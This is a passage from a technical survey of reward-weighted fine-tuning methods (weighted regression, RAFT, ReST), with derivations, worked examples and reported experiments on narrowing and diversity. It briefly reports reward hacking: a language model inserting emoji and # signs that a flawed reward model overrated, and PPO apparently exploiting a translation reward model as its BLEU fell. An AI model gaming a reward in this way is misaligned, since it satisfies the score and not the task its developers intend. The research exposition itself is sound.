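*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* makes the related argument that extra rounds can amplify a rare success only after the developer has found one. Suppose a verifier accepts one response in a thousand and the developer draws 100 responses in each of four rounds at β = 1. Exact refits would raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.27%, 0.73% and 2.0%, giving about a 95% chance of at least one correct response, compared with 33% for 400 draws from the base model. However, this assumes that the first refit makes correct responses more likely even if none were sampled, and there is a 90% chance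 that the first 100 responses contain none.

### Small tilts on purpose

Some methods for diffusion models combine many weak tilts into a strong one. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) splits a factor of exp(λr) into N factors of exp(λr/N). When each factor is close to 1, a first-order approximation is enough to determine how the model's denoising should change. The correction is λ/N times the covariance between the reward and a quantity already available to the sampler, so the method doesn't need the reward's gradient. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a concurrent version that Pachebat and colleagues call essentially the same.

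Their test is small and its results are mixed. The base distribution had two round clusters in a plane, and the reward should have moved both up by two units without changing their shape. A perfect model would fit the shifted clusters as well as the base model fit the original ones, with a negative log-likelihood of about 3.3 (lower is better). The tilted models scored between 6.3 and 7.2, although Pachebat and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the target. More tilts did not reliably improve the fit. The scores for 20, 50, 100 and 200 tilts were 6.48, 6.94, 7.23 and 6.34, while training time rose tenfold.

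The evidence from language is better. In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, rose from 16.8% to 81.3%. They compared steps of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 in 1/β with equal compute, and 6 worked best. They suggest that small steps let fitting errors accumulate over many rounds, while large ones set a target too far away to fit well.

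In a separate maze task, large steps left a model producing a few nearly identical paths, while small steps combined with variance reduction in the updates preserved many good ones. With exact refits, step size wouldn't affect the final distribution at a given total tilt, so this looks like a failure of fitting. Chen and colleagues also report that their Countdown model kept a "mode" that a rival method lost: puzzles that need multiplication or division. Accuracy on those puzzles rose from 1.95% to 2.78%, against 0% for the rival. The difference is small, and it concerns which puzzles the model can solve, so it doesn't show variety among answers to the same puzzle.

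### Clipping

Very large weights can destabilize training, so Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20. The cap raises the effective sample size but changes the target. In the four-answer example at β = 0.25, capping the weights of C and D, which are about 181, raises the effective sample size from 21% to 30% but also raises B's share of the target from 3% to 20%. Answers whose weights exceed the cap keep the relative probabilities they had under μ, however much their rewards differ, so the cap slows narrowing among the best answers.

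With β = 0.05, an advantage of only 0.15 reaches the cap, and an advantage of −0.15 has a weight of about 1/20. Unless the advantages are tiny, the weighting is close to a filter that keeps whatever beats the average, and the exponential formula describes the practical algorithm poorly.

Clipping also makes V matter within a single prompt. Without V, the four weights at β = 0.25 range from e^4 to e^12. All exceed the cap of 20, so clipping makes them equal and the target is μ.

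Truncation bias can grow quickly once a few samples dominate. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied weights that correct for outdated samples, which differ from reward weights but have the same problem with extreme values. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the deviation due to truncation appeared when the effective sample size fell below half, and by step 30 it was 152 times its initial floor.

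### Old samples slow the tilt

Peng and colleagues keep the latest 50,000 samples in a replay buffer and add about 2,000 each round, so μ is a mixture of roughly the last 25 models. The new model is one tilt ahead of that mixture, whose average member is 12 rounds behind the current model. If the tilts are gentle, it therefore takes about 13 rounds to sharpen the model as much as one round with fresh samples would. If the buffer kept every sample, 100 rounds would sharpen the model only about as much as five rounds with fresh samples.

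This fits their experiments with buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 samples, where small buffers sometimes made training unstable and large ones made it steadier but slower. A developer who wants to preserve variety can use the buffer to slow the narrowing that the β/n rule predicts.

### A bonus for noisy rewards

The counterexample of Štrupl and colleagues showed that exponential weights favor responses with unreliable scores. For Gaussian noise, the size of this bonus has a simple formula. If a score is the true reward plus noise with standard deviation σ, its average weight is

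E[ exp( (r + noise)/β ) ] = exp(r/β) · exp( σ²/2β² ).

The noise has the same effect as adding a bonus of σ²/(2β) to the reward. If every response is equally noisy, the bonus cancels. Otherwise it can badly distort the target. Suppose answer A's score has a standard deviation of 1 and the other scores are exact. At β = 0.25 the bonus is 2 points, which puts A, the worst answer, level with the best ones. Because the base model already favors A, A's share of the target rises from 0.1% to 71%.

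Several rounds at a high temperature are much safer than one at a low temperature if the noise is fresh each round. Four rounds at β = 1 would normally match one at β = 0.25, but with fresh noise the bonus is worth only half a point, and A ends up with 0.6%. Extra rounds don't give the same protection against a reward model's fixed mistakes, because every round repeats them. Clipping also limits the bonus by capping the scores that noise inflates most, and methods that use only each response's rank avoid exponentiating the noise.

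Peng and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this type. Their derivation requires an average return inside the exponential, but they use the return from a single run and report that this works well in practice.

### The original control experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated-robot tasks, training each algorithm five times. PPO and SAC were leading algorithms at the time. The table shows average final returns.

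| Task | Reward-weighted regression | Advantage-weighted regression | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 1,161 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 4,920 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 1,391 | 2,769 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 2,617 | 5,805 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 695 | 8,048 |

Reward-weighted regression did as well as advantage-weighted regression at imitating a trotting dog, where both scored 0.86 out of 1. On a humanoid cartwheel, reward-weighted regression scored 0.03 and advantage-weighted regression scored 0.78.

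Peng and colleagues found that performance fell most when they removed either the replay buffer or V. They suspect that training without old data overfits the small fresh sample. If they kept the cap on weights when they removed V, the cap could explain part of the drop from removing V, since it would have made many weights equal. Policies they trained on fixed datasets of a million steps matched or beat the policies that had produced the data. All these experiments measured only reward, so they provide no evidence about variety.

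A more recent comparison also favors SAC. *SMAC* (2026) used advantage-weighted regression to continue training policies first learned from fixed data, and found the method stable but generally less efficient than SAC and another established algorithm, TD3.

### Uses in language models

The method is still used for language models, usually with changes. *YIELD* (2026) applies it almost as published, training a model on a fixed set of dialogues to draw information out of people.

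He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, add a second penalty for leaving the original model. If a is the price of leaving the original model and b the price of leaving the latest one, the target for each round is

π\*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(a/(a+b)) · μ(y)^(b/(a+b)) · exp( A(y)/(a+b) ),

where A is the advantage. Repeating this update on a fixed reward scale doesn't sharpen the model forever. If the latest model is π0·exp(k·r), the next has (b·k + 1)/(a+b) in place of k, and k settles at 1/a. The rounds therefore converge on the exponential target at temperature a, so the extra penalty removes the β/n effect.

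He and colleagues got the best results in their main ablation with a + b = 0.05 and a set to a tenth of that sum, so the limiting temperature is 0.005. They also divide advantages by their standard deviation and cap weights at 20. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the original model, a response reaches the cap when it is just 0.15 standard deviations above average, so the rule is again nearly a filter.

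They trained Qwen2-7B with scores from a larger model, and GPT-4-Turbo preferred its summaries to the original model's 98.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples did almost as well, at 98.1%, though its summaries averaged 409 characters instead of 250. The gap was larger on helpfulness, at 92.7% against 88.3%. Performance stayed near its best even with one response per prompt, which leaves no way to estimate V for each prompt. Normalizing across the batch may have partly replaced V.

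In *wd1*, Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025) report a much less favorable result for exponential weights alone. They also trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, for which weighted regression is attractive because the exact probability of a response is intractable and other algorithms need several estimates of it. With responses of up to 256 tokens, training this way lowered accuracy from 19.5% to 13.7% on Countdown and from 32.4% to 29.4% on the MATH500 problem set.

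Tang and colleagues point out that weighted regression raises the likelihood of every sampled response, even when all of them are wrong. This would be harmless with an exact refit, since equal weights leave the model unchanged, but with a finite sample the network learns to repeat the mistakes in that sample. Their temperature may also have contributed, because at β = 1, which their settings imply, a response with a reward of 1 has only 2.7 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.

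One remedy subtracts a second set of weights, proportional to exp(−A/β), to make low-scoring responses less likely. The two sets cancel when all the rewards are equal. Adding this second set raised accuracy to 51.2% on Countdown and 34.4% on MATH500. But some of the combined weights are negative, so training no longer fits the model to a tilted copy of itself. This brings back the problem that negative rewards cause in reward-weighted regression.

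## RAFT: training on the best of K samples

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) uses a simple selection rule instead of weights. The developer draws K responses to a prompt and keeps only the one with the highest reward. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe each round in three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep the best one for each prompt.
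3. Fine-tune the current model on the responses kept.

The rounds continue until the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues describe the goal as pure reward maximization, with all the probability on the best response to each prompt. But a single round has a less extreme target, the distribution of best-of-K winners, which is again the model's distribution reweighted toward higher reward.

### The target after one round

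Let F(y) be the reward quantile of response y, the probability that a fresh response from the base model scores no higher than y. Suppose rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen. For y to win, one of the K draws must be y and the other K − 1 must all score lower. Any of the K draws could be the winner, so the target is

p\*(y) = π0(y) · K · F(y)^(K−1).

Since F^(K−1) = exp((K−1)·log F), this is the exponential target with log F as the reward and β = 1/(K−1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and concludes that K sets the strength of the KL regularization. It also notes that the logarithm makes best-of-K better at avoiding bad responses than at finding excellent ones. At K = 8, the factor F^(K−1) is less than 0.01 for a median response and about 0.5 for one at the 90th percentile, compared with 1 for the top response.

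RAFT uses only the ranking of the K samples, so doubling every reward, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, doesn't change which sample it trains on. By contrast, with exponential weights, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. RAFT's insensitivity to scale is useful with learned reward models, whose scores are often badly calibrated. Dong and colleagues found that their reward model was overconfident when it predicted a strong preference.

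The disadvantage is that best-of-K ignores how much better the best response is than the others. It shifts the model toward that response just as strongly when all K are almost equally good as when they differ greatly, and if all K are bad, the model trains on the least bad one.

In the four-answer example, C and D tie, so suppose the developer chooses at random among tied draws. With K = 4, all four draws are A with probability 0.5^4, or 0.063, and all are A or B with probability 0.8^4, or 0.410. B is therefore selected with probability 0.347. The remaining 0.590 is split between C and D in their usual ratio of 3:1, giving C 0.443 and D 0.148.

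Best-of-K doesn't generally match the exponential target for the raw reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that approaches it by choosing randomly among the K draws, favoring higher scores. The KL divergence between the variant's distribution and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/K. A developer who cares about the size of reward differences could use this variant in step 2.

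### Keeping more than one response

The developer can also keep the best m of the K responses. A response then survives if fewer than m of the other draws beat it. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, show that its weight relative to the base model is proportional to

Σ C(K−1, j) · F^(K−1−j) · (1−F)^j, summed over j from 0 to m−1.

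Each term is the probability that exactly j of the other draws beat it. With m = 1, only F^(K−1) is left. (Anil and colleagues give the exponent as K, but their formula gives K − 1.) With m = K, the weight is 1 and the model doesn't change.

For a large K and a fixed fraction ρ = m/K, the weight becomes a step function. Responses in the top fraction ρ keep their relative probabilities, and all others get zero weight. This tilts the distribution more than best-of-K with the same acceptance rate. Keeping the top quarter of a large pool of the four answers gives B 0.2, C 0.6 and D 0.2, and eliminates A. Best-of-4 also keeps a quarter of the samples, but it leaves A with 6% and B with 35%, because some groups of four contain only weak answers.

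The same reasoning covers any filter. If a(y) is the probability that response y passes the filter, the responses that pass have the distribution π0(y)a(y), rescaled to sum to one, which is the exponential target for the reward log a(y) at β = 1. *Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO* is an earlier workshop paper on this connection by Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues (2025), but its title overstates the result. Exact filtering gives the optimum of a KL-regularized problem with a reshaped reward. Developers often use PPO to solve problems of this kind, but the two methods can behave very differently before they reach the optimum. The result is most useful for diffusion models, where the probability of a finished image is intractable, so developers can't compute the KL penalty directly but can impose it implicitly by filtering.

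The filter can also protect variety. For molecules that are either stable or unstable, Anil and colleagues keep one copy of each distinct stable structure in the sample. Suppose we draw 16 samples from the four answers and keep at most one copy each of C and D. C appears in 93% of such sets and D in 56%, so their ratio falls from 3:1 to about 1.65:1. Most of the methods so far preserve the ratio between equally good answers at best, but this one makes their probabilities more equal. For text, the method needs a way to recognize when two differently worded responses are the same, since exact duplicates of long responses are rare.

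### Repeated rounds multiply K

After an exact refit, the probability that a new response scores no higher than y is F(y)^K, because all K draws must score no higher. The second round therefore multiplies the distribution by K·(F^K)^(K−1), and the two rounds together give

π0 · K·F^(K−1) · K·F^(K²−K) = π0 · K² · F^(K²−1).

Two exact rounds of best-of-K have the same target as a single best-of-K² selection from the base model. Similarly, in a knockout tournament with eight groups of eight players, the best of the group winners is the best of all 64 players. By the same argument, T exact rounds equal a single best-of-K^T selection, so three rounds at K = 8 match best-of-512. Sessa and colleagues use this rule to reach strong selection while drawing only two samples at a time.

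Repeated best-of-K narrows the model much faster than repeated exponential weighting. With exponential weights, n rounds divide the temperature β by n, whereas three rounds of best-of-8 raise 1/β on the log F scale to 7, 63 and then 511, because each round ranks responses against an improved model. A response at the base model's 99th percentile keeps 93% of the top response's weight after one round, 53% after two and 0.6% after three. Similarly, keeping the top fraction ρ in each of T rounds leaves the top ρ^T.

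The KL cost follows from the distribution of F. Under the best-of-N target, F has density N·F^(N−1) between 0 and 1, and the average of log F is −1/N. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore

log N + (N−1)·(−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N.

The table shows what exact rounds at K = 8 would do. The average quantile, N/(N+1), is also the probability that a response from the new model scores higher than one from the base model.

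| Rounds | Equivalent N | Average quantile | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.998 | 5.24 |
| 15 | 3.5 × 10^13 | almost 1 | 30.2 |

Each round after the first adds about log 8, or 2.08 nats, but the gain in quantile soon becomes tiny.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which the literature often treats as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the draws. If a model has two equally likely answers and one is better, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as K increases. In the four-answer example, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because the base model already gives C or D a fifth of the time. After two rounds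 at K = 4, C and D together have 97% of the probability, and the divergence is 1.47 nats instead of the 1.84 that the formula gives.

### The LLaMA-7B experiment

In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in a public dataset of conversations, then ran RAFT with a learned reward model that matched 75% of held-out human preferences. Each round used 2,048 prompts.

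At K = 32 and a sampling temperature of 1.0, RAFT raised the average reward from 0.772 to 2.294, compared with 1.873 for the preferred responses in the dataset and 2.077 for the main PPO baseline. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's response to that baseline's 66 times and the baseline's 14 times. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's response 44 times and the PPO model's 32 times.

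| K | Sampling temperature | Reward of initial best-of-K | Final reward | Distinct-2 | Variety per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 0.772 | 0.250 | 0.597 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 0.230 | 0.581 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 0.237 | 0.588 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 0.263 | 0.605 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 0.258 | 0.611 |

Distinct-2 is the distinct n-gram score for two-word sequences. The last column gives the share of distinct words in each 100-word segment of the text, averaged over all segments.

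Training took 15 to 18 rounds at K = 8 and 10 to 12 at K = 16 or 32. These counts roughly fit the K^T rule, under which 15 to 18 rounds at K = 8 select as strongly as 9 to 11 rounds at K = 32. The match may be a coincidence, because the reward stopped rising long before selection could have been that strong.

Dong and colleagues also tried ranking responses by r − β·log(π/π0), where π is the current model, which penalizes responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. A penalty like this can stop the rounds from compounding without limit. At K = 8 and temperature 1.0, its effects were small:

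| KL coefficient | Reward | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 | 0.263 |
| 0.005 | 2.087 | 0.264 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 | 0.260 |

Larger penalties kept the model closer to where it started but lowered its reward somewhat. They had no consistent effect on distinct-2 and barely changed fluency.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards made PPO converge much more slowly but had little effect on RAFT at K = 32. Noise sometimes makes a worse response rank first, but the top-ranked responses are still much better than average, and an error shared by all the responses to a prompt cancels in the ranking. Ranking doesn't protect against a reward model's consistent mistakes, though. When Dong and colleagues trained against weaker reward models, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell. With the weakest reward model, RAFT's score peaked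 higher than PPO's and then declined significantly.

The method also worked on images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had become bad at producing small pictures, and RAFT raised their average aesthetic score from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes, compared with 415 minutes for a policy-gradient method. Training used only ten prompts, so it could have revisited each one many times, as the K^T rule assumes. Dong and colleagues measured the quality of these images but not their variety.

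### Why the model moved so little

According to the ideal formula, fifteen exact rounds at K = 8 would select the best of 35 trillion responses to every prompt, 30 nats from the base model. But after more than ten rounds of training, every trained model in the first table still has a lower reward than the initial best-of-K selection, which one exact round should have matched.

The run at a sampling temperature of 0.7 gives the best comparison, because Dong and colleagues also tested every model at 0.7. That run closed 54% of the reward gap between the starting model and the initial best-of-8 selection. If the rewards for each prompt are roughly normally distributed, that gain is what we would expect from picking the best of two or three responses. Ideal best-of-3 sampling has a KL divergence of only 0.43 nats from the starting model. The trained model's actual divergence could be larger,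 since training can also change a model in ways that don't affect its reward.

This is partly because the K^T rule applies to a prompt that returns in every round. Dong and colleagues had 82,147 prompts and used 2,048 per round, so even 18 rounds could cover at most 45% of them. Most prompts never had a winner, and hardly any had one in several consecutive rounds. A model can still learn general habits from other prompts' winners, such as giving more detail, but these habits won't make its answer to a new prompt as good as the best of trillions of samples. They found that at temperature 0.7 the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

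Each training prompt also contributed only one winning response, which the model was trained on twice. One example gives little information about how to redistribute probability over all possible responses. Sessa and colleagues found a similar weakness in a summarization experiment with a fixed target. Training only on best-of-8 winners, which minimizes forward KL, raised the reward quantile more slowly than minimizing a mixture of forward and reverse KL.

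The ceiling that Beirami and colleagues describe probably matters little here, because a conversational reply of about a hundred tokens is usually improbable enough to allow a divergence of 30 nats.

Measurement error makes the true drift harder to determine. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) found that the usual sampling estimate of KL is noisy and that some alternatives can have unbounded variance. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that KL can also be a poor guide to changes people would notice. In its experiments, there were large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect.

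Repeated selection follows the theory more closely when the fitting is better. In Sessa and colleagues' summarization experiment, repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 training kept improving after training toward a single best-of-N target (N = 4, 8 or 16) had leveled off. The trade-off between reward and KL was essentially the same. A later version for chat models, which followed a slowly moving average of the model's weights, increased the KL at a steady rate, as we would expect if each round adds about log K. Google used this version to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

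### Can n-gram counts detect narrowing?

Distinct-2 fell at sampling temperatures of 0.7 and 0.85 and rose at 1.0. Dong and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature gives a more diverse final model. Response length explains part of the difference, since the models trained at lower temperatures wrote longer responses, which lowers Distinct-2. But the order is the same for variety per 100 words, which depends much less on length, so the temperature effect looks real. It arises because low-temperature samples overrepresent the model's most likely wordings, and training on them makes those wordings even more likely.

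But both scores pool responses to 4,608 different test prompts, so the responses to each prompt could have narrowed severely despite the rise from 0.250 to 0.263. The small overall change in the model makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The scores are more useful for detecting repetition across prompts. In an earlier run, the reward model wrongly gave higher rewards to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began putting these symbols in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed because the diversity scores of the selected responses fell quickly. They fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting those responses before training.

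### Comparisons with policy gradients

RAFT learns only from the responses it keeps, while policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also make bad responses less likely. In recent comparisons of the two on problems with checkable answers, many researchers use the name RAFT for a method that keeps every correct response instead of only the best one for each prompt. That method's target is the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed, so if each round matched its target exactly, rounds after the first would change nothing.

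*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used this version on about 860,000 math problems, with four responses per prompt and new samples in every round. It also tested RAFT++, which corrects for slightly outdated samples and limits how much they can change the model. The table shows accuracy averaged over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
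|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The final scores are close, but RAFT++ improved faster at first. Its token entropy also fell much more quickly than GRPO's on both models. Around round 100, when its entropy was low, RAFT++'s progress slowed sharply, and GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues argue that training only on successes reduces exploration. In support of this, loosening the upper limit on updates kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.

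The entropy curves don't show how much variety the correct answers lost, because a model also loses entropy when it stops making mistakes. Exact filtering would cause that loss in the first round. A decline that continues for a hundred rounds suggests that the refits either changed the model more than the filter required or had not yet fully matched the filtered distribution.

Keeping every correct response also makes easy prompts dominate the training data. *Aletheia* (2026) measured the effect on models trained to judge code. Training on all correct responses gave a score of 51.2, keeping at most five per prompt gave 67.2, and RAFT++ scored 60.4. Dong and colleagues' original rule avoids the problem because every prompt contributes exactly one response.

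However, the original rule also trains on a wrong answer whenever all K are wrong. This may have contributed to a failure reported in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026). They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school math problems, keeping the best of eight responses to each. The table shows accuracy on new problems of the same type.

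| Model | Start | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 61.1% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.9% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 41.5% | 14.1% | 50.9% |

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. Their evidence comes mainly from the smallest model, where a version of GRPO that ignored below-average responses also ended below the starting point, at 35.6%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same version scored 70.6%, almost as high as full GRPO.

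*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports the least favorable result for filtering. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses before training. The model answered procedurally generated questions about sets of integers, with at most 100 training prompts. Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base in a single round and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. On test problems, GRPO beat this method by 8.4 to 10.9 points, even though Chaudhry tuned only the filtering method. Filtering left the accuracy of the model's most likely answer close to the original 67.3%.

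Filtering raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But rewarding a model only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%, so the gain from filtering may have come from better formatting. As a control, Lambert recommends training a second model on randomly chosen samples and checking that the model trained on reward-selected samples does better.

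Chaudhry then ran three rounds of filtering with fresh samples, which recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Xiong and colleagues refreshed their samples in every round and had thousands of times as many prompts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Easy prompts also dominated Chaudhry's filtered data. In the mixed set, hard problems made up 34% of the prompts but only 7% of the responses kept. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems, so a limit on responses per prompt, like the one in *Aletheia*, might have closed some of the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test one.

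Neither method increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 tries. The base model already solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, so the test left almost no room for improvement, though it could have revealed a large loss. The GRPO models solved about 96%, a difference within the uncertainty of such a small sample.

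## ReST and ReST^EM: filtering by a threshold or by correctness

RAFT ranks each response against others from the same model. As the model improves, the standard rises, and each round with an exact refit narrows the model further. A filter with a fixed absolute standard, however, has its whole effect in the first round if refits are exact. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) uses an absolute standard but raises it in stages, so it narrows the model by design. ReST^EM keeps only correct responses and never changes the standard.

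### Grow and Improve

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) alternate between Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the current model writes many responses to each training prompt, and a reward model scores them. In an Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold τ. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, reusing the same scored responses with a higher threshold each time. This saves computation because sampling new responses requires a lot of it.

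The thresholds came from the list 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Higher thresholds leave fewer examples, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so each Improve step starts from the previous step's model and uses a lower learning rate. The first threshold that removes anything should be above the data's average reward, so that a model matching the remaining responses has a higher average reward than before.

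To a first approximation, the target of an Improve step is the sampling model restricted to responses above the threshold:

p\*(y) ∝ π(y) · 1[r(y) > τ],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the first round, π is the base model. The practical target differs a little because the Grow step samples at a temperature of 0.8, which favors the model's likelier wordings.

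The dataset also includes the original human translations, subject to the same threshold, so the full target is a mixture of human and model text. Gulcehre and colleagues include them to keep the model from diverging. In their German–English experiment, with 100 samples per source sentence, human text made up only about 1% of the data before filtering. At that share, halving the gap between the model and the human distribution would take about 70 exact rounds at a constant threshold, even if every human translation passed.

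### Why a fixed filter acts only once

Let f(y) be 1 if response y passes the filter and 0 if it fails, and let Z = Σ π0(y)f(y) be the base model's pass rate. As long as Z is above zero, an exact refit gives

π1(y) = π0(y)f(y)/Z.

Every response from π1 passes, so its own pass rate is 1. Filtering and refitting again gives

π2(y) = π1(y)f(y)/1 = π0(y)f(y)²/Z = π0(y)f(y)/Z = π1(y).

The third equality holds because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The same argument applies to later rounds, so the model stops changing after the first round. Responses that pass keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

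Suppose the developer applies a threshold τ1 and then a higher threshold τ2. Anything above τ2 is also above τ1, so f1·f2 = f2. With exact refits, a series of rising thresholds therefore gives the same result as the highest one alone. The lower thresholds help in real training by letting the model learn from a large dataset before it moves to a small one.

In the four-answer example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 3. A threshold of 1.8 is just above the base model's average reward of 1.70.

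| Filter | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Above 1.8, one round | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| Above 1.8, ten rounds | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| Above 1.8, then above 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Above 2.5, one round | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.56 |

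Raising the threshold removes B, which the first filter had accepted. If C and D are the only correct answers, a correctness filter also produces the last row, whether it runs for one round or many. Total entropy falls by half, but all the lost variety involves wrong answers. The two correct answers keep their 3:1 ratio, and the entropy between them stays at 0.56 nats.

Filtering repeatedly by a reward of 0 or 1 has the same effect as filtering once, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but the effect of weighting by graded rewards compounds. A threshold set at a quantile of the current samples also has a compounding effect, because it rises after every refit. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST with this kind of threshold and one Improve step per Grow step. In ReST, the list of thresholds ends at 0.99, so the intended narrowing stops there. Translations with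 rewards above 0.99 keep their relative probabilities even if their rewards differ slightly.

The proof also requires the filter to be consistent, either always passing a given response or always rejecting it. If a noisy grader passes a response with probability a, the response's weight after n rounds is a^n. If two equally good answers pass 90% and 80% of the time, the first would have about 3.2 times the weight of the second after ten rounds.

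A model that can't represent the filtered distribution also keeps changing. Suppose it can only produce numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter accepts numbers between −2 and 2. If the curve starts centered at 1, the accepted numbers average 0.72, and refitting moves the center there. The new curve still produces some numbers above 2, which the filter removes. The next two refits move the center to 0.53 and 0.40, and it continues toward 0.

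Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze this kind of process for linear regression with a fixed accept-or-reject verifier. They prove that the model converges to the center of the verifier's range of plausible values. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges, but not where. Early gains can therefore reverse if the verifier is biased, even though the filter never changes. A language model is much more flexible than a bell curve, but the example shows why repeated filtering can have an effect in practice when the ideal formula predicts none.

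### Machine translation with ReST

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on German–English, Chinese–English and English–Chinese translation. The reward model, Metric X, scored translations without comparing them to a human reference. The table shows average rewards on German–English validation sentences, now on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
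| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, with three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

PPO had access to about as much training data as ReST with one Grow step. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues say the drop may mean that PPO was exploiting the reward model.

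The refits were far from exact. By the fourth Improve step, the threshold was at least 95 on this scale, so a model that matched its target would have averaged more than 95. The actual average was 77.8 on new sentences, so limited generalization may explain part of the gap. The second Grow step gave the model another set of samples to learn from while its fit was still incomplete, and it added 5.3 points.

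In another experiment, choosing the best of fewer than 10 samples from the best ReST model matched choosing the best of 200 from the supervised model. After three Improve steps, the best of 200 reached the maximum reward. Best-of-N selection can only help if samples differ in reward, so the model had not collapsed to one translation per sentence. However, a model that had fully learned to stay above a threshold of 0.99 would gain almost nothing from selection, so the remaining variety is partly due to incomplete learning.

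A single threshold also leaves hard sentences with little or no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues tried giving each sentence its own threshold, set at a percentile of the scores for that sentence. The results were similar to using a global threshold, and gains leveled off above the 90th percentile.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST they judged to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They scored one Grow step highest, even though a second raised the reward. The reward model had known flaws, such as sometimes giving a translation a higher score when a sentence appeared twice. High thresholds make such flaws more serious because responses with mistakenly high scores survive the filter.

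### ReST^EM as expectation-maximization

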